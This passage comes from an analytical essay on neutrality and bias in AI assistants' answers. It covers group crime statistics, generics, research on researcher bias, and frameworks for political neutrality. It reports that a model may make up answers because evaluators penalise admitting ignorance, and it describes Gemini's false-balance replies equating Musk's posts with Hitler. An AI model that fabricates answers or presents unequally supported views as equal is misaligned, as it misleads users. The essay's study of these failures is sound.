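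Training can also change how much evidence a model needs before it makes a claim, without anyone choosing that threshold. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a model may invent an answer because human evaluators would rate it poorly for admitting that it does not know. Those evaluators would in effect be penalizing the model for not answering, and so lowering the threshold.

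### Whether researchers' findings follow their politics

Many research choices are open to judgment, so researchers can get different results from the same data, but their political views may explain little of the difference. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Researchers' prior beliefs and expertise barely predicted their results, and more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after Breznau and colleagues had recorded every decision they could identify.

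In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed 1,253 statistical models from 71 of the teams and reached a different conclusion. Before the work began, the teams' members had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. Other participants had rated each team's methods without knowing its results.

| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimated effect | Average rating of methods |
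|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Unfavourable | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

A positive effect means that immigration increases support for social programmes. The raw gap between the average estimates of teams favourable to immigration and those unfavourable to it was 0.033, but it grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines, skills and experience. The larger gap is about the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of adjusted estimates. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of it, including whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals.

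They say the 2022 study missed this because its main test compared teams while holding their design choices constant. If politics affects results through those choices, such a test will hide the effect.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but attributed them to a coding error. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), an article about their critique, the adjustment for disciplines put four teams in categories of their own, so they had no other teams to be compared with and did not influence the estimated effect of ideology. These teams' 80 results contradicted the hypothesis, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once Auspurg and Brüderl included them.

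In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism and point out that they had already acknowledged the small sample. Borjas and Breznau found an effect in 88% of the 883 versions of the analysis they tried, using a lenient test of significance. Auspurg and Brüderl found none in 81 of their 84 versions, and the three exceptions were the original analysis and two close variants of it.

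The critics have the better case at present. The gap is small in the raw data and becomes large only after one particular adjustment, which needs a good explanation. The result is also fragile because it depends on how four teams are coded. Only nine teams had unfavourable views of immigration, and some researchers may have hidden such views because the organisers would see their answers. It also isn't obvious which result a supporter of immigration would want. One reader of the article about the critique pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for social programmes.

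The wide spread of results is much better established than any link with politics. But not all critics of the 2022 study found the spread alarming. The University of Leeds' *Research on the reliability and credibility of scientific research sparks major debate* lists a response by Maya Mathur, Christian Covington and Tyler VanderWeele, whose title describes the effects as "consistently small" even though their statistical significance varied.

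Even a firm link between researchers' politics and their results would not show that they were weighing how serious a mistake would be, as Rudner described. Borjas and Breznau suggest a simpler possibility, that researchers stop looking for alternatives once they find a result that makes an appealing story. The experiment did not record which models the teams tried and discarded, so it cannot show whether researchers demanded more evidence for a dangerous claim or stopped at a welcome answer.

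## True statements about groups that mislead

Well-supported claims can still mislead by what they leave out, as when Grok mentioned the El Paso shooting but not the murder of Brian Thompson. Sen (1980) argued in *Description as Choice* that every description selects the relevant statements from all the true ones, so truth alone doesn't make a description good. For example, telling someone who is choosing a hospital that 40 patients died there last month is a bad description unless they also hear how many patients the hospital treated. The same sentence might be enough for someone deciding how large a mortuary the hospital needs.

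In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners take more from a statement than its literal meaning. They normally assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means giving enough information, staying relevant and not saying things without evidence. If the words alone seem to fall short of this, listeners look for an unstated belief that would explain why the speaker chose them. Grice called what the speaker conveys this way an implicature. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy student and mentions only good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, since the teacher must know more and has chosen not to write it.

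"Immigrants committed 300 violent crimes here last year" works in a similar way. Mentioning immigrants would seem pointless if they offended at the same rate as everyone else, so listeners infer that they offend more. The sentence would still be true if they offended less. A speaker can block the inference by adding "which is below their share of the population". The inference is also weaker if someone had asked for that number, because the speaker then had another reason to mention immigrants.

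### Shares, rates and risks

Imagine a city of 1,000,000 people, of whom 100,000 belong to group A. Last year 1,200 residents committed a violent offence, 300 from group A and 900 from the rest of the city. Two percentages are easy to confuse:

- The share of violent offenders who belong to A is 300/1,200, or 25%.
- The share of A who are violent offenders is 300/100,000, or 0.3%.

Bayes' rule connects them. The share of offenders who belong to A equals the share of A who offend, multiplied by A's share of the population and divided by the share of the whole population who offend:

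0.003 × 0.1 / 0.0012 = 0.25

Someone who hears that a quarter of violent offenders come from group A, and concludes that a member of A has a one in four chance of being violent, overestimates the risk by a factor of about 83.

In the rest of the city, 900 out of 900,000 people committed a violent offence, or 0.1%. Members of A were therefore three times as likely to do so, but the absolute difference was only two people in every thousand. Three-quarters of the offenders also came from outside A, and 99.7% of A committed no violent offence. A writer who wanted to alarm readers would cite the threefold difference, and one who wanted to reassure them would cite either of the last two figures.

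### Totals, rates and adjusted rates

The comparison changes again if A contains more young men, who commit more violence than other people in most populations.

| | Group A: people | Group A: offenders | Rest of city: people | Rest of city: offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 40,000 | 264 (6.6 per 1,000) | 90,000 | 495 (5.5 per 1,000) |
| Everyone else | 60,000 | 36 (0.6 per 1,000) | 810,000 | 405 (0.5 per 1,000) |
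| Total | 100,000 | 300 (3 per 1,000) | 900,000 | 900 (1 per 1,000) |

To adjust for age and sex, analysts can calculate how many members of A would have offended at the rates for people of the same age group and sex in the rest of the city. This gives 220 young men and 30 other people, or 250 in all. The actual number was 300, so A's adjusted rate is 1.2 times that of the rest of the city, down from three times before adjustment.

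The rest of the city has more offenders in total, but A has the higher rate both before and after adjusting for age and sex, though the gap is much smaller after adjustment. The totals show where most of the city's offenders come from. The unadjusted rate is the one to use for forecasting crime if 10,000 more people like the present members of A moved in, because the newcomers would include many young men. The adjusted rate is better for asking whether anything about A besides age and sex is connected with violence, but it doesn't show what that might be. The remaining 20% could come from poverty, culture or the way police record crime.

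Analysts can adjust crime rates for more than age and sex. Denmark's Ministry of Immigration and Integration publishes one crime index adjusted for age and another adjusted for age and socio-economic differences. Adjusting for income is useful for comparing equally poor people of different origins. But if employers discriminate against a group, and the resulting poverty leads some members into crime, the adjustment hides part of the effect of belonging to that group. To choose an adjustment, analysts therefore have to decide which differences the question is about.

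### Foreign nationals in prison in England and Wales

In government data, foreign nationals' share of prisoners is roughly what their numbers would predict, but lower than their ages would predict. The Guardian reported an analysis by the Migration Observatory, a research centre at Oxford University, in which foreign nationals made up 12.4% of prisoners with a recorded nationality and about 12% of the population. Young adults commit more crime whatever their nationality, and a larger share of foreign nationals are young adults. If courts had imprisoned foreign nationals at the same rates as British citizens of similar age, about 15% of prisoners would have been foreign nationals.

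A prison count is an imperfect measure of offending. It includes people awaiting trial, and Ben Brindle of the Migration Observatory told The Times, as quoted by LBC, that courts are less likely to grant migrants bail. This raises the foreign share of prisoners, while deporting some foreign prisoners early lowers it. The count also overrepresents crimes with long sentences, because those offenders stay in prison longer.

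Conviction figures avoid some of these problems but can lead to a different conclusion. For sexual offences, the Migration Observatory found that foreign nationals were over-represented among people convicted or cautioned but under-represented in prison. It lacked the data on age and sex needed to adjust the conviction figures in the same way.

The choice of comparison population also matters. One commentator pointed out that foreign nationals received one in seven convictions for sexual offences but made up only one in ten people. UnHerd replied that they made up more than 13% of people aged 16 to 59, which almost removes the difference. Using that age range is a reasonable rough correction, since people over 60 commit fewer crimes, but it does not fully adjust for age and does not adjust for sex at all.

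"Foreign nationals" is a broad category. UnHerd reported that Afghans and Somalis appear to commit sexual crimes at much higher rates than British nationals. Rates for small national groups are especially sensitive to errors in population figures. Full Fact's *Are ‘Channel migrants’ 24 times more likely to go to prison* examined a Conservative claim about people who cross the Channel in small boats. The analysis behind the claim reportedly divided prisoners in 2025 by populations from the 2021 census, which recorded 2,133 Somali passport holders in England and Wales. Another 1,430 Somalis arrived in the UK by small boat between 2022 and March 2025. If they all settled in England and Wales and nothing else changed, using the census figure would make the Somali imprisonment rate look about two-thirds too high. Full Fact's *Is Reform UK right to claim ‘illegal migrants’ are 24 times more* adds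 that the analysis seems to have counted all prisoners of the nationalities it covered, however they had reached the country.

The differences are much larger in other data. *Store forskelle i udlændinges kriminalitet* (2026), from the free-market Danish think tank CEPOS, uses official registers to compare convictions by citizenship. There were 331 convictions per 100,000 Danish citizens and 1,133 per 100,000 citizens of a group of mainly Middle Eastern and North African countries that also includes Pakistan and Turkey. The second rate is 3.4 times the first, but almost 99% of that group had no conviction in the count. CEPOS notes that men and young people commit more crime, so part of the gap may reflect the age and sex of those who migrate.

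The Danish categories also affect the result. CEPOS's comparison counts immigrants who have become citizens as Danish. Justitsministeriet (2025), the justice ministry, instead classifies people by origin. It defines "descendants" as people born in Denmark with no parent who was both a Danish citizen and born there. Its "non-Western" category includes both Japan and Somalia. Statistics Denmark's conviction statistics exclude small fines and people who arrived and left within the same year.

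### Generics and dangerous traits

People often summarise such figures with generics, which are statements about a kind with no stated quantity, such as "immigrants are violent" or "men are violent". No simple threshold determines which generics sound true. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, although only female ducks lay eggs.

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argued in "Generics: Cognition and Acquisition" (2008) that people accept a generic statement about a group on the basis of few cases when the trait is dangerous. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true, although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. Her explanation is that failing to generalise about a danger can be fatal, while being too cautious usually does little harm. The same habit could produce prejudice if people hear of one terrorist attack by a Muslim and come to accept that "Muslims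 are terrorists".

The philosopher Jennifer Saul points out that danger alone can't be enough to make people accept a generalization. A report that an office chair exploded and killed someone doesn't lead people to accept "office chairs explode". On Leslie's account, people must also think that other members of the group are disposed to do the same. They treat the chair's explosion as a freak accident, but may treat a terrorist attack by a Muslim as evidence of what Muslims are like.

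In 2010, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues tested how people interpret generic statements about invented animals. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Some participants read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated how many lorches had them. Others learned that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the animals had a trait and judged whether the generic was true. The first group's estimates averaged about 95%, while the percentages at which the second group answered "true" averaged about 70%. Statements with "most" produced no such gap. Participants also accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive traits more readily than generics about neutral ones.

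A participant who accepted the generic only at 50% and above would score 70%, and one who accepted it every time would score 50%. The 70% result therefore doesn't mean that most people accepted generics at 10%, though some did.

Later tests give weaker support to Leslie's claim about danger, especially for groups of people. In *Differences in the evaluation of generic statements about human and non-human categories*, Tasimi, Gelman and colleagues told 400 adults what percentage of "Krens" were dangerous or wonderful, then asked them to rate the truth of "Krens are dangerous" or "Krens are wonderful" from 1 to 7. When Krens were tools, the average rating was 4.69 for "dangerous" and 3.86 for "wonderful". When they were people, the averages were 4.29 and 4.07, too small a difference to rule out chance. In a repeat with 800 adults, danger again had a clear effect only for objects, but the difference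 in effect between objects and people was not statistically significant.

Cella and colleagues also found that danger did not make people more willing to accept generics about human groups. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, reanalysed data from one of those experiments, including participants the original analysis had excluded, and found an effect about as large as that of making the trait five percentage points more common. They also found small effects in their own three experiments on animals. When they asked 199 people about standard examples such as "sharks attack bathers", acceptance of those describing dangerous traits ranged from 47% to 96%, so philosophers may have overestimated how obviously true these sentences sound.

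The most recent test, *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026), separated the effect of a trait's danger from the effects of how common it is in a group and how much more common it is there than in another group. In the study, 175 students saw figures for pairs of invented alien groups and rated generic statements about them. How common the trait was in the group accounted for 66% of the variation in ratings. Danger mattered only when about half the group had the trait, and then by just 0.14 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

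Leslie may still be right about real prejudice, since nobody already fears Krens or aliens. But these experiments don't show that a dangerous trait makes people generalize about a human group from a few cases. The evidence on how people interpret generics they hear is stronger. Cella and colleagues found the gap between acceptance and interpretation for human groups as well as animals, although participants inferred lower percentages for dangerous traits than for neutral ones. Rhodes (2025) reviews evidence that children who hear generics about an invented group, such as "Zarpies", may conclude that most members share the trait and would develop it wherever they grew up. "Members of A are violent" is therefore a poor summary of a rate of 0.3%, even if A's rate is three times that of other people.

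### Whether to state group rates plainly

Some people think an answer should state group rates plainly, because withholding them misleads readers and reduces their trust. Reporting in Germany provides some evidence for this. On New Year's Eve 2015, men committed hundreds of sexual assaults on women, mainly in Cologne. Most newspapers followed the press council's guidelines and did not mention the suspects' origins. When the police later said most of the suspects were asylum seekers, many people on social media accused the press of a cover-up.

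In July 2016 the *Sächsische Zeitung*, a regional newspaper in Saxony, announced that it would always give offenders' origins, including when they were German. Keita, Renault and Valette (2022) studied the effect in *The Usual Suspects*, using 402,819 articles about crime from 25 newspapers and surveys of the same people over several years. Compared with other papers, the *Sächsische Zeitung* became about eight percentage points more likely to disclose an offender's origin, mostly because it identified more Germans. Concern about immigration fell in areas where it sold well, relative to other areas. The effect was modest, as an estimated 2.6% of the readers who could have changed their minds did so.

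Keita and colleagues suggest that readers had seen too few reports identifying German offenders and so overestimated the share of offenders who were foreign. Readers may also have taken the omission of a suspect's origin to mean that the suspect was foreign, an implicature in Grice's terms. But the newspaper was describing individual suspects rather than publishing group rates, and the study measured attitudes to immigration, not trust in the press. The study supports consistent disclosure more directly than it supports stating group rates without explanation.

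Others think that group rates need context because readers will turn them into judgments of individuals. In "On the Psychology of Prediction" (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants how many engineers and lawyers were in a group. Participants used those proportions to guess a person's job when they knew nothing else about the person, but largely ignored them after reading even an uninformative description. A reader thinking about a stranger on the street is closer to knowing nothing else. Applying a rate of 0.3% would give that reader little reason for fear, but applying the group's 25% share of offenders would give them a great deal. Using the share as if it were the rate is an error of arithmetic, so objecting to it doesn't require accepting moral encroachment.

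Statistics can also change views about policy. In "Racial Disparities in Incarceration Increase Acceptance of Punitive Policies" (2014), Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt told white New Yorkers that either 40% or 60% of a prison population was Black. Among those given the lower figure, 33% were willing to sign a petition against the city's stop-and-frisk policing, compared with 12% of those given the higher one. The sample was small, and the experiment did not test whether explaining the figures would have reduced the difference. Selective reporting may also affect how people vote. Keita and colleagues cite a study of Switzerland's 2009 vote to ban minarets, which estimated that support would have been 4.1 percentage points lower if newspapers had not over-reported violent crime by foreigners relative to crime by natives.

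This evidence is a stronger argument against giving only a group's share of offenders than against giving group rates. Hetey and Eberhardt's participants read what share of prisoners were Black, not what share of Black people were in prison. In Saxony, reading about German offenders more often seems to have corrected people's beliefs. Giving both groups' rates per person, and stating how much of the difference age and sex explain, addresses much of the concern about individuals without hiding the figures.

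Context can also mislead. An assistant would slant its answers if it always mentioned poverty when giving a high crime rate for immigrants but never when giving one for poor natives. Long explanations can bury the number the user asked for, and a user who notices this may trust the next answer less.

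## What neutrality means and whether it is possible

An assistant that gives context for one group's crime rate but not for another's can get every fact right and still fail to be neutral. People use "neutral" in several senses, and an answer can be neutral in one sense but not in another. The word can mean that the author doesn't intend to favour a side, that the answer doesn't in fact help one, that it gives the sides equal space, or that it applies the same rules to both.

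### Aim, effect, space and procedure

Most of the careful work on neutrality comes from political philosophers, who ask whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that the principles from this work also apply to private actors such as AI developers.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls wrote that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one outlook on life over another, which is neutrality of aim. Neutrality of effect is more demanding because it requires that no side actually gains an advantage. Dai and Xiao recount in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) that Rawls thought it "futile" for a state to pursue neutrality of effect, since its institutions inevitably influence which outlooks attract followers. Even free speech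 and freedom of religion make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their members. Defenders of state neutrality therefore usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

Neutrality of aim has the opposite weakness, because it counts too many policies as neutral. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, imagines legislators who make one church official only because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. They don't aim to promote the religion for its own sake, but most people would deny that the policy is neutral. Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, which means giving rival ways of life equivalent help. A town that opens a field to every sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if there are too few cricketers for a game.

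In a written answer, the nearest equivalent is equal space, which means giving each side as many words or arguments as the other, whatever readers conclude. Fair procedure means using the same definitions and standard of evidence, whichever side they disadvantage. Rawls similarly described a procedure justified by values such as impartiality and consistency.

The CSIS figures for the past decade show that an answer can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. An assistant that reports 112 deaths from right-wing attacks and 13 from left-wing ones gives each side one number and counts both by the same rules. The developer may have no wish to hurt the right, but the answer probably helps the left. Counting doubtful killings only when the attacker was on the left would bring the totals closer together but make the procedure unfair. A writer with a partisan aim can give each side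 200 words and fill one half with weak arguments. People with no partisan aim can still apply their rules unevenly, which is what Jensen and Cooter accused CSIS of doing.

It is doubtful whether a language model intends anything in the relevant sense, so neutrality of aim is mainly a standard for the people who build and instruct it. The other three can be checked by examining the answers or their effects on readers.

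### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's policy of neutral point of view is probably the best-known attempt to turn neutrality into a working rule. Editors have to cover every significant view found in reliable sources, without adding a bias of their own. Under the test of due weight, the space each view gets should match its prominence in those sources rather than its popularity with the public or among editors. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't discuss modern believers in a flat Earth. As a rough check, Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, suggested that an editor can easily support a view held by most experts from standard reference works, and can easily name prominent supporters of a view held by a significant minority. A view that fails both checks probably doesn't belong in the article.

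Wikipedia's neutrality policy relies on fair procedure. It rejects giving every view equal space, and it doesn't promise to affect every view equally, since the flat-Earth view plainly comes out worse. The procedure is only as fair as the choice of which sources count as reliable. If legacy media really did miss or misclassify left-wing attacks, Musk's complaint that Grok was "parroting legacy media" would apply to Wikipedia too.

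Some evidence suggests that the procedure helps. In "Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?" (2018), Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on US politics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, looking for phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favoured. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats on average, but the difference shrank as editors revised the Wikipedia article more often.

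Due weight is less useful for ranking questions. An editor can use it to decide how much space to give a measure, but not how much the harm matters. Nowrasteh counts deaths largely because they are easy to count. If most researchers do the same, deaths will take up most of the article for reasons that have little to do with the seriousness of other harms, such as arson.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

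Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give both theoretical and technical reasons for thinking that no AI system can fully achieve it:

1. Every answer on a political topic takes some kind of position. Even a commitment to neutrality puts tolerance and civility ahead of other values.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too.
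3. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that an act was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
5. People produce and select the training data and judge the model's answers, and their biases pass into the model, often unintentionally.
6. A model's answers vary by chance, so a model that was neutral on average could still be biased in a particular answer.

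The first premise is true, but it shows only that a neutral party can't be neutral about everything. In Patten's example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. Its reason is not neutral, but it is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Similarly, a developer who values tolerance can be neutral between left and right as long as the reasons for tolerance don't favour either. Waldron (1998), in *Neutrality, Political*, suggests that liberals should perhaps accept that their neutrality is superficial compared with the values it rests on.

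For the second premise, Fisher and colleagues draw on Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010). If one citizen wants −4 units of some policy and another wants 6, the state can be equally far from both by choosing 1. But if a third citizen wants 1, that choice favours the third citizen, and no number is equally far from all three. Iwasa notes that the state could come close by choosing 1,000, since all three would then be almost equally disappointed. Equal distance is a poor definition of neutrality because it makes 1,000 more neutral than 1. The argument also applies best to a state, which has to choose one policy, whereas an assistant can describe all three positions without adopting any of them.

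The third premise is about effects. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz discusses Alan Montefiore's example of two children who ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. Raz concluded that neutrality can be unfair, not that the father wasn't neutral. Raz also considered a war between Somalia and Ethiopia in which Uruguay could have sold both countries something that only one of them lacked. If withholding the goods counts as hindering that country, Uruguay has to start selling to stay neutral. But on the ordinary understanding, starting to sell militarily useful goods to one side during a war would break its neutrality. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline, the situation with which people compare its conduct.

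The fourth premise shows that neutrality is hard to verify, not that it is impossible. Neutrality is also easier to verify in an assistant than in a government, because testers can ask a model the same question thousands of times with the sides swapped. The fifth premise is the most serious in practice, since nobody has a method for removing every bias from a model's training. The sixth matters to the person who gets a slanted answer, but random variation that cancels out across many users favours neither side overall.

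Together, the premises make a convincing case that no assistant can be completely neutral in every sense at once. The case is strongest against neutrality of effect. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible if people accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. In this kind, the justification for a principle doesn't depend on one way of life being superior.

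### Whether some answers are more neutral than others

Even if no answer is fully neutral, some answers can be more neutral than others, just as some lines are straighter than others although none is perfectly straight. Some people conclude instead that no answer is more neutral than another, but Fisher and colleagues reject that inference. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and argue that developers should try to approximate it.

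Raz is an awkward source of support for the claim that neutrality can be approximated, because Iwasa reads *The Morality of Freedom* as denying that a state can do even that. Both claims can be true if they concern different conflicts. Raz distinguished comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything relevant to a conflict, from narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of the conflict. Someone who sells food but no weapons to one side in a war could be narrowly neutral without being comprehensively neutral. Raz thought the state's task required comprehensive neutrality, because a conflict over how to live involves the whole of life. A question about which side killed more people involves much less, so an assistant has a better chance of being neutral about it than a state has of being neutral about everything.

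Dai and Xiao compare neutrality with fairness in prediction, where the impossibility is mathematical. Imagine a program that predicts which defendants will commit another crime. If p is the share of a group who do, V is the share of the program's positive predictions that turn out to be right, and M is the share of reoffenders it misses, then the share of harmless people it wrongly flags is

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

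Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups, and half of one group and 40% of the other do. In each group, 80% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 20% of those who reoffend. The program will then wrongly flag 20% of the people who don't reoffend in the first group and about 13% in the second. These three rates can't all be equal across the groups unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. But Dai and Xiao cite tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying competing definitions of fairness once the researchers allowed small differences.

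There is no such formula for neutrality, but people can still compare answers on its different senses. An answer that reports deaths and incidents for both sides under one set of rules does better on aim, space and procedure than one that describes only right-wing attacks and calls conservatives dangerous, so it is more neutral whatever positive weights those three are given. Other pairs are harder to rank, because an answer that gives each side one paragraph does better on equal space, while one that follows due weight may do better on procedure. "Which answer is more neutral?" is therefore also a ranking question, and as with "violent", people can sometimes answer it without agreeing on the weights.

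### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations, which apply to a single answer, to a whole AI system, or to the market for such systems.

| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | Frustrates users and can withhold important information |
| Answer | Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Can confuse users or introduce a subtle bias |
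| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone has to decide what is reasonable; long answers; false balance |
| Answer | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | Prevents useful personalisation |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own politics | Can reinforce users' biases |
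| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's known biases | Users can be influenced even when they know |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Offering systems with different biases | Contradictory answers; some systems may spread misinformation |

They rate each approximation for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control over what information to see. None does well on all five, though uniform neutrality fails only on the user's control. They rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but it neither informs users nor leaves them in control. Refusal can also produce a bias that can't be seen in any single answer, for instance if a system refuses political questions mainly when they come from one side.

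An assistant that avoids a value judgment can still imply one. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies only that they currently get 30%, the user may hear it as an endorsement of 30%.

Reflective neutrality is hardly neutral when the question has a factual part. If an assistant told conservatives that the left had killed more people over the past decade, and told liberals that the right had, it might give neither side an overall advantage, but it would misinform one of them. Uniform neutrality avoids this, but a model can still give everyone the same slanted answer.

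Approximating neutrality at the level of the market depends on people knowing how the available systems differ. For this reason, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" describing a system's leanings on several dimensions and their likely sources, such as the training data. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label. Whoever decides would also have to choose which political dimensions to include.

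### Leaving the weighing to the reader

Reasonable pluralism presents several views, but a more precise method for ranking questions is to state the measures and what each one implies, and let readers weigh them. For the first half of 2025, an assistant using the CSIS counts could report that the left had more incidents and the right caused more deaths, and that the ranking reverses at the point where one death counts as much as two incidents.

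This is the best case for neutral reporting. A reader who cares mainly about deaths and one who cares mainly about incidents can both accept every sentence, because the conditional restatement lets them decide how much each measure matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a common principle of state neutrality, under which a state should not justify its actions by appealing to ideas of the good that are open to reasonable disagreement. The method also fits this principle, because the assistant appeals to no such idea when it says which side comes out worse on each measure.

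But someone still has to choose the measures. Suppose there are six, and each of the two groups is worse on three of them. An answer that lists only four can show either group as worse on three, without making a false statement or giving any measure an explicit weight.

One reply is to let each side propose measures. On political violence, the list would include the deaths that Nowrasteh counts and the arson and vandalism that the Washington Examiner wants counted. This removes much of the assistant's discretion, though someone must decide who speaks for each side, and a harm that neither side cares about may be left out. Another reply is to keep every measure that could change the ranking under plausible weights and omit the rest. That works only where data exist, and deciding which weights are plausible also requires judgment.

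Developers can also choose a list of measures before they know which side it helps, and use it whichever side the user asks about. This makes the procedure fairer even if the list is imperfect. Finally, the assistant can name the measures it left out and offer to add them, which takes little effort but relies on readers to accept the offer.

None of these replies removes the value judgment, but they make it smaller and easier to challenge, because a critic can name a missing measure and ask what difference it makes. The weights hidden in "more violent" are much harder to challenge. The objection therefore shows that reporting can't be free of values, but it doesn't show that a reporter must favour the left or the right.

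### False balance and the Gemini answer

False balance means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal. An assistant can do this if it assumes that giving each side equal space is enough to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can mislead users about how credible each view is. They also note that information quality may differ between political viewpoints, in which case equal treatment could mean including misinformation.

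On 25 February 2024, the statistician Nate Silver posted the answer Google's Gemini gave to the question "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" According to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*, Gemini replied that it was "not possible to say", that people had criticised Musk's posts as insensitive and harmful, and that Hitler's actions had led to millions of deaths. It left the decision to each individual. NDTV reported that a Google spokesperson called the answer "appalling and inappropriate" and said the company was updating Gemini so that the response would no longer appear.

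Gemini gave relevant facts in another reply, which Business Today (2024) quoted. It stated that Musk's posts had not been shown to incite violence and that Hitler's actions had directly caused millions of deaths, but still added, "There is no right or wrong answer". Stratechery reported that Gemini also responded that it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, had caused more harm.

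In form, these answers resemble the method of leaving the weighing to the reader. Gemini listed a harm on each side and left the judgment to the user. But "it is not possible to say" means that facts and reasonable weights don't settle which harm is worse, and in this case they do. Hitler's actions were worse in deaths, injuries, imprisonment, destroyed cities and incitement to hatred. Because they were worse on every count, the ranking stays the same however the counts are weighted, and it is false that it depends on one's values.

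Someone could challenge this ranking by adding a measure on which the posts do worse, such as the number of people annoyed by a joke online. Suppose the posts annoyed 200 million people. The Holocaust alone killed about six million Jews. For the posts to rank as more harmful than those deaths, one murder would have to be less bad than annoying about 33 people. The ranking would no longer hold for every possible weight, but it would still hold for every weight a reasonable person could defend.

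An assistant can decline by saying that it doesn't compare people in this way, which makes no claim about the harms. That would be unhelpful but not false, although a user might infer that the comparison was difficult. Sometimes "it depends" is the correct answer, as with the CSIS counts for early 2025, where each side was worse on one measure.

The philosopher Steven Wall has proposed a similar principle for states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall would have a state be neutral only between ideals that reason cannot rank as better or worse. For an assistant, this would mean using Sen's partial ordering and leaving a ranking open only where reasonable weights produce different rankings.

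### Answers that change nobody's mind

Neutrality of effect, taken strictly, would require an answer to leave every reader's opinion where it was. Bayes' rule shows what this would cost. A rational reader's odds that a claim is true change like this:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the information would be if the claim were true as if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the left or the right killed more people in the past decade, and then sees a count of 112 killed by the right and 13 by the left. If the reader thinks such a count would be 20 times as likely if the right had killed more than if the left had, the odds that the right killed more move from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%.

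The odds stay the same only if the ratio is 1, meaning the information has no overall bearing on the claim. An answer that moved no rational reader would therefore have to contain nothing relevant, or relevant facts that cancelled out exactly. When the evidence favors one side, an assistant could reach that balance only by leaving some of it out. The same problem arises if the assistant may change minds but has to move equal numbers of people in each direction. Accurate information will mostly move people who were mistaken, and most of them may be on one side.

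A defender of neutrality of effect could compare readers' opinions after an answer with what they would think if they knew all the relevant facts, rather than with what they thought before. An answer would then be neutral if it pushed nobody away from their informed opinion. This is a more sensible goal, but it no longer rules out answers that help one side. It also differs from asking whether people on both sides approve of an answer, since readers can approve of one that has just changed their minds.

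Effects can still guide the choice between answers that are equally accurate and complete. If readers remember the first figure best, then in the comparison for early 2025, always giving deaths first will favour the left and always giving incidents first will favour the right. A developer could have the assistant vary the order between users, which would remove that advantage without hiding either number.

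## How an AI assistant comes to weigh harms

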